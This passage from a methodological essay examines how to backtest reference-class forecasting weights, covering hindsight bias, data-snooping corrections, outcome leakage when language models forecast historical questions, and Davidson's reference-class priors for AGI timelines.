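| Wonders of the nineteenth century | 100% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Forecast** | | **18%** | **45%** |

Equal weights give 38%. Because the flight happened, the sceptic's similarity weights score much worse than equal weights (0.67 against 0.39), while the modern rater's weights score better (0.30). All three forecasts use the same classes and base rates, so whether similarity weights beat equal weights depends only on who did the rating. Chanute or Langley might honestly have chosen the modern rater's weights in 1900, but a researcher today can't know whether he or she would have agreed with them or with Newcomb.

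Hindsight also suggests new classes. One is inventions for which a light petrol engine was the last missing part, such as the motorcycle. A forecaster in 1900 could have named the engine, but had no good reason to think everything else was nearly solved. Chanute, in *Recent Experiments in Gliding Flight*, listed at least ten separate problems that flight involved, and the motor was only one of them. Wright thought the main remaining obstacle was balance and steering. Another class that hindsight suggests is inventions by mechanics who paid for their own work, which comes to mind because the Wrights owned a bicycle shop.

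If the researcher adds the petrol-engine class, with a base rate of 90%, the equal-weights forecast rises from 38% to 48%. Under a scheme that gives the new class half the weight and divides the rest equally among the others, the forecast rises to 64%. Hindsight improves both forecasts, but it helps far more when the scheme can concentrate weight on the new class.

Period sources don't solve the problem completely, because someone still has to select them. Newcomb's article is famous largely because he was wrong, and Chanute is famous partly because the Wrights succeeded. George Sutherland is less well known. His 1901 book of forecasts, quoted by Stærk (2011), in *visions of air-ships hovering over a doomed city*, treated both submarine and aerial navigation as misdirected ingenuity. The US Navy had bought a working submarine the year before, so his own comparison could have supported either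 side. (A strict test dated 1900 would exclude all three sources from 1901, but they still show which comparisons came to mind before the outcome.)

Hindsight also affects which questions researchers choose. Newcomb mentions that Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and try to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Someone in 1900 might have put rainmaking on the same list of questions as flight. A modern researcher who remembers only flight would build a test that rewards every weighting scheme that gives high forecasts.

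### The cost of trying many schemes

Equal weights have nothing to adjust. Similarity weights require a list of features, a scale and a rule for how quickly the weight falls with distance, and estimated weights require a choice of how much past data to use. A researcher can easily try 20 versions of either and compare each with equal weights. Even if none is truly better, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false success, as with the 20 schemes for combining economic forecasts.

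The best version's score is misleading too. Suppose each version's forecasts differ from the equal-weights forecasts by about 12 percentage points, as 21% differs from 33%. With 100 questions, the best of the 20 versions will appear to improve the Brier score by about 0.02 through luck alone, which is more than the 0.015 that the right weights would gain. Reporting only the best score therefore favours the schemes with the most settings.

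A simple correction is to test each version at 0.25% instead of 5%, which brings the chance of any false success down to about 5%. But versions of the same scheme usually give similar forecasts, and this correction doesn't account for that, so it is too strict and can miss a real improvement.

The reality check that Genre and colleagues used accounts for this similarity. White (2000) introduced it in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*. Data snooping means using the same data more than once to choose or test a model. White considers it practically unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to study.

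1. For each scheme, calculate the average improvement over equal weights, and note the largest.
2. Draw questions at random from the data, with repeats allowed, to make a new set of the same size. Use the same draw for every scheme, and draw neighbouring dates together if their outcomes are related.
3. Calculate each scheme's improvement on the new set and subtract its improvement on the original data. This shows how much the results vary by chance when no scheme has a real advantage.
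4. Record the largest of these numbers, and repeat many times.
5. If fewer than 5% of the recorded numbers exceed the original winner's improvement, luck is an unlikely explanation for it.

The test has to include every scheme that someone tried, but researchers can rarely reconstruct the full list from published work. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998) faced this problem in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* when they applied the method to rules for trading on patterns in past prices. They started with the rules from an earlier study and added many others that traders might have tried.

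*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, by David Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu, addresses a related problem. Its method divides the record into an even number of blocks and finds every way to choose half of them, which gives 70 splits for eight blocks. For each split, the researcher picks the scheme that scores best on the chosen blocks and checks where it ranks on the rest. The estimated probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which that scheme falls below the middle of the second ranking. If all the schemes are equally good, this will be about 50%.

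White's method corrects the claim that the best scheme beats a benchmark, while Bailey's measures whether picking the backtest winner is a reliable way to choose a scheme. Both are worth running, because a scheme could pass Bailey's test by consistently beating poor rivals and still do worse than equal weights.

Neither method detects hindsight in the ratings. If a rater knew every outcome, the similarity weights will do well in all eight blocks and in every random draw. An ordinary hold-out set has the same problem unless someone who didn't know the outcomes rated its cases.

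### A procedure for a blind test

Researchers can limit most of these problems by dividing the work between people and fixing each decision before anyone scores the forecasts.

1. One person draws the questions by a fixed rule from a source older than the forecast date, such as every invention discussed in one magazine in 1900. Failures and forgotten projects stay on the list.
2. People who don't know the outcomes list the reference classes. For famous events, they use classes from period sources chosen by the same kind of fixed rule.
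3. Others, also without the outcomes, decide which cases belong in each class and rate their similarity. They see disguised descriptions and the data as first published.
4. The team records the lists, the ratings, every scheme and every setting, then locks the record.
5. The team uses some of the questions to choose settings and scores the hold-out set once.
6. The report gives the results for every scheme, including those that did badly, and applies White's test to the best.

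The people rating the cases should also say which ones they recognised. If similarity weights beat equal weights only on recognised cases, hindsight is the likely reason. Green and Armstrong removed the forecasts of experts who had identified the conflict, which protects the score from hindsight but rules out this comparison.

Locking the record prevents later changes, but it doesn't help people remember what they expected. Rubin, in a post on preregistration and hindsight, describes a survey of 351 researchers presenting work at conferences. Those who had preregistered their plans were no less likely to report that their results were expected (the correlation was −0.01). The survey relied on self-reports, so it is weak evidence on whether registration changed their analyses. But in a backtest the outcomes exist before the plan, and registering ratings from someone who already knows those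 outcomes only preserves the hindsight bias.

Blind ratings also have a drawback. People who have never heard of a dispute may know too little to judge what resembles it, and a disguised description can omit the detail that an expert would have noticed. A blind test can therefore make similarity weights look worse than they would have been if a well-informed forecaster had set them at the time.

No procedure can produce a blind rater for the most famous outcomes. Even someone who has never heard of the Wrights has grown up with aeroplanes, and disguising a flying machine well enough to hide what it is would remove most of what makes the question interesting. But hindsight usually favours the modern rater's similarity weights, so it could easily be the reason if they beat equal weights on such questions. A win for equal weights deserves more trust because it comes despite that bias.

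## Language models tested on questions whose answers they may know

A blind test of weighting schemes involves listing reference classes and rating their similarity for hundreds of questions, which is slow and expensive when people do it. A language model could do this for thousands of past questions in a day. For each question, it would name several classes, estimate their base rates and rate how closely each class resembles the case. A program would then combine the base rates twice, once with equal weights and once with similarity weights, and score both forecasts.

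The outcome of a historical question may be in a model's training data or in documents it finds during the test. Human raters can also know the outcome, but most people have never heard of the Gurkha war, which a large language model's training data almost certainly covers.

### Unreliable dates

Most companies publish a training cutoff for their models, the date when the training data should end. Researchers often treat questions that resolved after the cutoff as safe for testing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, explains why this can fail.

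Paleka and colleagues give the example of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. In October, newspapers had discussed a possible visit, so the model could have guessed, and its answer doesn't prove a leak. The researchers recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only questions that resolved after the model's release.

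Search engines are harder to control. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January–September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

Even a page from before the date limit can leak information about later events through its position in the search results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world famous only during the pandemic. A model that searches for precedents could have the same problem, because the top results may be cases that later events made important.

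*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured how often date filters fail. With Google's filter, 71% of 393 resolved questions had at least one result containing important information from after the forecast date, and 41% had one that gave away the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55% of 389 questions. A model's Brier score was 0.24 with leak-free documents and 0.10 with documents that had strong leaks. Leaks were most common for the oldest forecast dates, in 2021 and 2022, probably because website owners had had more time to update the pages. A test that goes back decades could therefore have even more leaks.

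### When the question reveals the answer

A model can sometimes work out the answer without having read it. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because nobody could score the question yet if she were still alive.

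They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. One such question asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. By 2024 it could only have resolved yes, because it could not resolve no until 2036.

This affects weighting schemes even if the forecaster never notices the clue. Suppose someone asks in 2020 whether each of 100 events will happen by 2040, and 20 have happened by 2026. A researcher who then collects the resolved questions gets 20 events and no failures, so the scheme with the highest forecasts scores best. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by now. "Will a person fly before 1910?" meets this condition.

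Questions written from old news reports have a different flaw, because news covers what happened, often in detail that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One data set includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. A reference class of ordinary Detroit streets gives a base rate close to zero, which is a sensible forecast but would score badly on the test. On the data set's yes-or-no questions, even weak classifiers reached more than 80% accuracy by using shortcuts in the questions.

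### What a small leak does to the score

Let $p$ be the forecast a model would have made honestly, and $y$ the outcome. Suppose that a leak moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way toward the outcome. (Here $w$ is the strength of the leak, not the weight on a reference class.) The new forecast is

$$p' = p + w(y - p),$$

so its error is $p' - y = (1-w)(p-y)$. Squaring this error gives a Brier score of $(1-w)^2(p-y)^2$, which is lower than the honest score by the fraction

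$$1 - (1-w)^2 = w(2-w).$$

A leak with $w = 0.1$ lowers the Brier score by 19%, and one with $w = 0.5$ lowers it by 75%. For small leaks, the proportional reduction is almost $2w$.

Leaks of this size are hard to notice. In the running example with equal weights, a leak of 0.1 changes a forecast of 33% to 40% if the event happened and to 30% if it did not. The date-filtered searches had a much larger effect. If the questions with and without leaks were equally hard, the fall from 0.24 to 0.10 corresponds to a $w$ of about 0.35.

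If the leak moves every scheme's forecasts the same fraction of the way to the outcome on every question, all the scores fall in proportion and the schemes keep their order. But knowing the outcome can also distort a model's similarity ratings, as it can a person's. If the event happens on 21% of questions like those in the running example, equal weights score 0.181, and the right weights would improve this by 0.015. Similarity ratings with no real information would produce the same improvement if they moved forecasts just over 4% of the way to the outcome, from 33% to 36% when the event happens and to 32% when it doesn't.

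### Planting leaks in a model

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the training data could not have contained the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, by up to 0.061. The likely reason is that models know more about the lead-up to events that happened soon after their cutoff, which is legitimate knowledge but produces the same pattern as a leak.

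They also prove that testing on more questions can't solve this problem. If a model scores 0.15 on old questions, the scores alone can't show whether it would have scored 0.15 or 0.25 without already knowing any of the answers.

Zhang and Stadie studied leaks of known size by training two copies of an open model on news-style documents about past forecasting questions. The two sets of documents were nearly identical, but only one included the outcomes. For each of 988 questions, the researchers randomly chose to include 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents in each set.

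The copy that read outcomes had no advantage on questions with no documents. One document improved its Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 documents by 0.063. Zhang and Stadie estimated $w$ from how far the forecasts moved, and the estimate rose from 0.24 with one document to 0.42 with 64.

They then sorted the questions into five groups by difficulty, measured by the error of the copy that had not read the outcomes, and used $w(2-w)$ to predict the improvement in each group. With 64 documents, the score improved by 0.010 in the easiest group and 0.128 in the hardest. The predictions fell within the margin of error for four of the five groups with 16 documents, and for three of the five with 64. The largest miss was in the hardest group, where the formula predicted too much improvement because the forecasts moved less far toward the truth.

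The formula is therefore a good rough guide, at least for this one model. It also implies that leaks matter most for outcomes that were surprising and widely written about later, such as powered flight. Leaks would distort a backtest on famous inventions much more than one on forgotten pay disputes.

Zhang and Stadie measured only the twin copies' forecasts. The copies could also have rated how closely past cases resembled each question. This would have repeated Fischhoff's experiment with language models and shown whether reading an outcome changes similarity ratings as well as forecasts.

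### Adjusting the score for leaks

Zhang and Stadie propose estimating the leak with a second model that could not have known the answers. Suppose the tested model scores 0.05 better on old questions than on new ones, and the difference is 0.03 for the second model. That 0.03 must come from something other than leakage, so the estimated leak is 0.02. Adding this to the tested model's measured score of 0.15 on the old questions gives an adjusted score of 0.17.

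This method found no significant leak in five models that had looked suspicious on the simple comparison. But it could reliably detect only leaks of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model, and even the smallest of these is about three times the 0.015 at stake in the choice of weights. The estimate also depends on the second model used for comparison. For one of the five, using the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the estimated leak to 0.055.

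A separate test found an apparent leak in GPT-5.5. Its score changed by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, compared with forecasts that related models made before the answers were known. The estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff. In the experiment with planted leaks, a similar measure gave 0.052 when the true average leak was 0.024, so the 0.078 is better treated as evidence of leakage than as a measure of its size.

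Adjusted scores can't make a test that goes back decades reliable, because the second model would need to lack information about the outcomes but otherwise use recent knowledge in much the same way as the model being tested. Every commercial model has been trained on the answers to questions from 1900, and models that haven't are far less capable.

### Frozen archives

In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) replaced live search with a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments written between January 2024 and January 2026. Each has an exact timestamp, so the database can exclude anything published after the forecast date. To prevent leaks through training data, they used only models older than the questions.

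They tested nine open models on 216 markets from Polymarket. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, by as much as 23% (from 0.234 to 0.179), so search can help even without leaks.

The archive hurt forecasts most on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a certain song would be number one that week. Most songs never reach number one, and without the archive the models stayed close to that base rate. With it, they found excited posts from fans and raised their forecasts, letting details about the case pull them away from a good outside view.

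The 216 markets are a poor set for testing weights, though. Ye and colleagues kept only markets for which the archive contained strong evidence for the outcome that occurred, so they used the answers to choose the questions. They also balanced the outcomes, so 49% of the markets they kept resolved yes, compared with about 17% of the original markets. Always forecasting 17%, the true base rate, would have scored 0.14 on the original markets but scores 0.35 on the balanced set, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The balanced set would therefore unfairly penalize any scheme that relied on accurate base rates.

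FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes a different archive. While a question is still open, the forecasting company's research programs search the web, and it stores the 10,000 to 20,000 pages they find. It later tests its forecasters using only those pages. Its second collection has 1,500 questions. That is more than enough for the earlier example, which needed about 340 independent questions, as long as not too many of the 1,500 depend on the same events. FutureSearch could compare equal and similarity weights on this collection with little extra work, but it reports no such comparison.

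Neither archive goes back far. The median market in HINDCAST closed 23 days after the forecast date. FutureSearch says its tests can cover only a few months, because an earlier forecast date would require an older and much weaker model. Old newspapers have reliable dates and could form an archive for 1900 or 1950. This would stop leaks through search, but a modern model would still have learned the outcomes from its training data.

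### Filtering what a model writes

If an answer can't be removed from a model, a researcher can try to stop the model from using it. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) developed a filter that divides the model's reasons into claims and checks when each became public. The filter removes any claim that became public after the forecast date, prompts the model to search again, and checks the new claims. The model then makes its final forecast from the question and the approved claims.

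They measured leakage as the share of the reasoning that came from later information, weighting each claim by how much it changed the forecast. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5, one of the three models they tested, on 1,942 questions that had resolved before its cutoff.

| Method | Leaked share of reasoning | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only earlier knowledge | 5.2% | 0.195 |
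| The same, with the model reviewing its claims | 1.6% | 0.201 |
| Search with a date filter | 13.1% | 0.146 |
| Search with a date filter, then claim filter | 1.8% | 0.161 |

The claim filter removed most of the measured leakage and kept much of the improvement from search. Some of that improvement may still be hindsight. A model whose training data included the outcome can select true, properly dated facts that support that outcome, and each of those facts passes the filter.

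Another experiment asked Qwen3.5 to rank shares by their returns over the six months from December 2019, which included the first months of the pandemic. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. The model scored 0.704 with the instruction alone and 0.613 with the claim filter. Zhang and colleagues treat the drop as a correction for what the model remembered about the pandemic. But 12% of the filtered reasoning still came from later information, so the remaining 0.113 above chance may not reflect forecasting skill either. For US Supreme Court cases, the filter barely changed the score (0.815 before and 0.818 after), perhaps because earlier rulings already provide most of what a forecaster needs.

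The filter has a more basic weakness for similarity ratings, because it can't detect whether knowing the outcome influenced a rating. The claim "Both armies were fighting in mountains" would pass because it was true before the Gurkha war ended, but rating that similarity 3 or 8 is a judgement with no publication date to check. Fischhoff's students read the same facts and disagreed about their relevance because some had been told an outcome. A claim filter can be run on questions from any decade, but it doesn't address this problem, and Zhang and colleagues did not test weighting schemes.

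### Models trained only on old text

The most direct remedy is to train a model on text that contains nothing about the outcome. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's libraries. The model has 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its training text contains 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while modern models usually train on trillions.

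Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM about 1,744 historical events. One version gave correct information that was not in the question for 20.3% of events before the cutoff and 0.6% of later ones. They traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library had dated by their first volume. A journal founded before 1913 could therefore bring in issues from decades later.

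The 0.6% understates how much text about later events the model has read, since it fails to recall most of what it should know. If it recalls a fifth of the events it has read about, it may have seen text on 3% of the later ones. If it knew the answers to 3% of the questions in a backtest, and those questions were of average difficulty, a score of 0.181 would fall by only about 0.005. A leak that small still allows a useful comparison of weights, though it would distort the comparison more if it were concentrated on surprising outcomes.

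A bigger concern is that these models may not be good enough to rate similarity. On a set of difficult school science questions, most with four choices, TypewriterLM got 27.9% right, barely better than guessing. The larger Talkie-1930, trained on text up to 1930, got 35.6%. It correctly named the US president in 1936, so later information has leaked into its training data too.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930, using 866 questions based on texts from the period. Talkie-1930 did best when models were scored on the probability they assigned to authentic answers compared with false or modern ones. But when models wrote their own answers, the version of Talkie-1930 trained to follow instructions scored 22.6% on questions of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 96.1% for GPT-6 Astra. A researcher who asks Talkie-1930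 to list reference classes will probably get a poor list, so it might be safer to supply the classes and measure which comparison the model rates as most probable.

Underwood and colleagues also found that Talkie-1930's answers sounded about 13 years too modern on average. Telling the model to write as if it were 1880 doesn't remove what it read about the following 50 years, so a backtest with this model should use a forecast date near 1930. For TypewriterLM, the date would be near 1913, and almost any ten-year question about Europe asked then would depend on the First World War. Hundreds of such questions could provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Paleka and colleagues recommend repeating backtests from several forecast dates for this reason.

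That requires a family of models with different cutoffs, and several exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on old Polish text, lists ChronoGPT, with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. ChronoGPT would allow a test of weights over about two decades. Ranke-4B could go back further, although all its cutoffs fall in the period around and between the two world wars.

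StoriesLM, a family of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, may suit similarity weights better, although the models are tiny. They turn a passage into a list of numbers rather than writing answers, and the distance between two lists can measure how similar the passages are, much like the distances between film scripts in the box-office study. A researcher could take descriptions of past cases from newspapers of the time, calculate the distances with a model from the same year, and compare the resulting weights with equal weights on the same cases. Nobody would have to rate the cases, but someone would still have to choose them without looking at how they ended.

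None of these papers reports a test of weighting schemes. Luo and colleagues mention forecasting from a past date only as a possible use of TypewriterLM. Underwood and colleagues tested how well models imitate a period, not how well they predict later events.

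## Why AI has too few resolved questions for such a test

Blind ratings and models trained on old text are useful only where there are outcomes to score. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have no outcome yet, and the first arrival of AGI would provide only one.

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses four reference classes to estimate how likely AGI was, as of the end of 2020, to arrive by the end of 2036. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving, so his forecast is an outside view.

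### Four classes for one question

Davidson treats each year since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field, as one attempt. He uses the same adjusted version of Laplace's rule as for conjectures, with a chance of $1/m$ in the first year and $1/(m+N)$ in the year after $N$ failures. Multiplying the chances of failure over the next $k$ years, and subtracting the result from 1, gives a chance of success within those years of

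$$\frac{k}{m+N+k-1}.$$

His central value for $m$ is 300. With 64 failed years and 16 years to go, the chance is 16/379, or 4.2%.

The reference classes are meant to help choose $m$. The table shows what each implies, according to Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published the report.

| Reference class | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible goals of a serious scientific field | At least 1% | At least 7% | Most |
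| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 9% | At most 33% | Some |
| Other ambitious technologies that scientists are now pursuing | At most 9% | At most 33% | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | 25% | Least |

Davidson gives the most weight to ambitious scientific goals because AGI has been a central aim of AI research from the start, well-funded organisations are pursuing it, and most experts think it is possible. He lists 11 successes in this class, with a median completion time of 75 years. In his formula, a median of 75 years means an $m$ of 76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, and AGI may be unusually ambitious. To allow for both, he uses a central value of 300 for $m$, which implies a median of 299 years. He chose this fourfold increase by judgement because he has no count of the failures.

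His class of transformative technologies has two examples, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He assumes that the chance of such a technology in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives between 1/130 and 1/40 for 1957, far higher than two in 10,000 years would suggest. AGI is only one of the technologies that could transform society, so its chance should be lower. He gives the class limited weight because it has so few members.

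The class of other current technologies works as a check on the method. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies and a forecaster gives each the same chance as AGI, the expected number of breakthroughs may be implausibly high. Davidson expects fewer than one such breakthrough in two decades. He puts little weight on this class because the check is hard to apply cleanly.

The mathematical conjectures have by far the best data. The AI Impacts list implies that a conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved each year. He gives this class the least weight because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. The forecast therefore depends mostly on classes for which nobody has counted the failures.

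### Weights in words and weights in numbers

Davidson did not use a formula to combine these classes, and three of the four provide only an upper or lower limit. Backtesting a weighting scheme requires that someone else be able to apply it to another technology and get the same answer as its author would. "Most weight" and "some weight" are too vague for that.

If we treat the limits as estimates, the four classes give 1%, 9%, 9% and 6% for 2036. Equal weights then give 6.25%, and made-up weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1 give 4.7%. How we interpret a single class can change the result more than this change in weights does. Davidson draws a lower limit of 1/3000, a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic estimate of 1/50 from the class of ambitious scientific goals alone. These correspond to 0.5%, 4% and 12% by 2036.

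Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, stresses that the choice of classes makes a very big difference to the conclusions. (It gives his first-year chance as 4%, but that is his result for 2036. A first-year chance of 4% would give 15% by 2036.)

Davidson does use numerical weights for a different choice, how to measure effort. Counting calendar years gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting growth in the total work done by AI researchers gives 8%, and counting growth in the computing power used to develop the largest systems gives 15%. These estimates are higher because both quantities have been growing quickly. He starts with 30% on each measure and 10% on AGI being impossible, and his final estimate is 8%.

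He set these weights by intuition. His low estimate uses 50%, 30%, 0% and 20%, and his high estimate uses 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Applying those weights to the same three central results gives forecasts of about 4% and 10%. His published range is wider, from 1% to 18%, because he changes the other inputs too.

### What decades without success can teach

The lack of AGI so far is evidence about the weights. Davidson describes a forecaster who starts in 1956 with equal weight on two rules, one with a first-year chance of 1/100 and the other with 1/1000. The chance of 64 years without AGI is 99/163, or 61%, under the first rule and 999/1063, or 94%, under the second. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 39% and 61%. The forecaster's chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4.4%, compared with 5.2% if the weights had stayed equal.

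The table shows the same calculation for other pairs of rules. The pair 1/170 and 1/300 is not one of his examples, but it uses his estimates from conjectures and from ambitious scientific goals.

| First-year chances | Weights in 1956 | Weights at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 and 1/100 | 50%, 50% | 17%, 83% |
| 1/100 and 1/1000 | 50%, 50% | 39%, 61% |
| 1/170 and 1/300 | 50%, 50% | 47%, 53% |
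| 1/1000 and 1/10,000 | 50%, 50% | 49%, 51% |

Failure is good evidence against very optimistic rules. Laplace's original rule, which gives a first-year chance of one half, would fall from 50% of the weight to 2% if paired with a rule that gives 1/300. But failure does little to distinguish between the rules a careful forecaster would still consider, including those from two of Davidson's classes.

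Waiting longer doesn't help much. The absence of AGI in the five years after 2020 lowers the weight on the 1/100 rule by less than one percentage point. The weight would fall to 20% only after about 490 years without AGI in total, and it could never fall below 9%, however long AGI failed to arrive. Under both rules, the yearly chance of AGI falls as the years without it accumulate, so their forecasts become more and more alike. Even the arrival of AGI in 2036 would raise the weight on the 1/100 rule only to 78%.

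Some of the apparent learning from years without AGI comes from having less time left. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowers Davidson's central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. In the calendar-year version with a first-year chance of 1/300, the same change lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 2.9%, but the forecast would have fallen to 3.0% even if the yearly chance had stayed the same.

How much the weights change also depends on when the forecaster starts counting failures. In another of Davidson's examples, a rule based on fast growth in the number of researchers starts with half the weight, and a calendar-year rule has the rest. The researcher rule falls to 38% if the count starts in 1956, but only to 48% if it starts in 2000. Someone who thinks serious work on AGI began recently can therefore exclude most of the failures.

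These changes are small, but a forecaster can't consistently ignore them. Davidson imagines a button that either never makes a sound or makes one on half of all presses, with equal weight on each possibility. If the forecaster keeps those weights fixed, the chance of a sound is 25% on every press, and the chance of at least one sound in three presses is 58%. But the forecaster also gives a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of hearing one can't be more than 50%. To be consistent, the forecaster has to put more weight on the button never making a sound after each silent press.

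### Objections to the method

AI research builds on earlier work, so it isn't a series of separate attempts with equal chances of success, and AGI was unlikely to arrive in 1957. Davidson replies with a model in which AGI needs several independent parts that can be completed in any order. If the chance of success within the first century stays at 25%, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with 100. He concludes that his choice of inputs matters more than the model's form.

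This reply works only if the forecaster has no idea how many parts are still missing. Davidson also considers a forecaster who knows that three independent parts remain and applies Laplace's original rule to each. Each part has a 20% chance of being finished by 2036, so the chance of finishing all three by then is 0.8%. Knowledge of this kind can easily change the forecast more than any choice of reference classes.

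Another objection is that the method would give sizeable probabilities to absurd events, such as discovering the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that those events call for different inputs, because people have tried to turn lead into gold for far longer, no serious field is working on it today, and it may well be impossible. These adjustments are sensible, but we make them knowing that alchemy failed.

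Critics might also ask whether the method distinguishes easy goals from hard ones. Davidson accepts that his judgements may not change with small changes in the goal, but says that a grandmaster-level chess program would need different reference classes. Chess is at least a resolved question, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in a match in 1997, 41 years after the Dartmouth conference. The formula gives a 12% chance of success by then if the first-year chance is 1/300, and 46% if it is 1/50. The higher figure scores better, but chess comes to mind as a test partly because a machine succeeded at it.

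A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* went further, arguing that there is no clear-cut first trial to assign a probability to, and called the whole prior useless. But Davidson shows that a forecaster can drop the idea of trials and treat the formula as a direct statement of how much effort AGI might take. He expects other reasonable formulas to change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two, though he admits his argument for this is not watertight.

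Davidson's reviewers also proposed other reference classes, including hard business problems and very old ambitions such as immortality and teleportation. One academic review, *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), opens with a complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions throughout the text. Davidson explains his weights partly in the report and partly in separate documents on each class, so anyone applying his reasoning to another technology would have to piece the procedure together.

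### How many questions a test needs

In the running example with base rates of 10%, 30% and 60%, equal weights give $a = 1/3$ and the unequal weights give $b = 0.21$. If $y$ is the outcome, the unequal weights improve the Brier score on one question by

$$(a-y)^2 - (b-y)^2 = (a-b)(a+b-2y).$$

If the event happens in a share $q$ of such questions, the average improvement is $(a-b)(a+b-2q)$, and its standard deviation across questions is $2(a-b)\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. When 21% is exactly right ($q = 0.21$), the average improvement is 0.015 and the standard deviation is 0.10.

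Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, and the result is the standard error. For a test at the 5% level, the measured improvement must be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true improvement were exactly that large, half of all tests would miss it. To catch it 80% of the time, the true improvement has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. Solving for $n$ gives

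$$n = \left(\frac{2.80 \times 2\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{a-b}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.80 \times 0.815}{0.123}\right)^2 \approx 340.$$

This is a favourable case, because one of the schemes is exactly right. The table shows some less convenient ones.

| Forecasts compared | True frequency | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 33% and 21% | 21% | 340 |
| 33% and 21% | 25% | 3,100 |
| 8% and 4% | 4% | 750 |
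| 6.25% and 4.7% | 4.7% | 5,900 |

If the true frequency is 25%, the unequal weights are still better, but by so little that the test needs nine times as many questions. The forecasts of 8% and 4% match Davidson's overall estimate for 2036 and his estimate from calendar years. Testing that difference would require about 750 independent technologies, each followed for 16 years. The last row uses the equal weights and the invented weights for his four reference classes.

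Large errors are much easier to find. If a method correctly gave each of 20 independent technologies an 18% chance of arriving, there would be only a 2% chance that none arrived. A small historical test could therefore show that a method is far too optimistic, even though it couldn't show which of two reasonable sets of weights is better.

### What correlation does to the count

Questions about AI share causes. One better training method, or one shortage of chips, can affect dozens of outcomes.

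If each score has variance $s^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of the average of $n$ scores is

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent scores has variance $s^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

| Questions | $r = 0.002$ | $r = 0.01$ | $r = 0.05$ |
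|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 50 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 334 | 91 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 476 | 99 | 20.0 |
| No limit | 500 | 100 | 20 |

However many questions there are, the effective number can never exceed $1/r$. To reach 340, the average correlation would have to be below 0.003.

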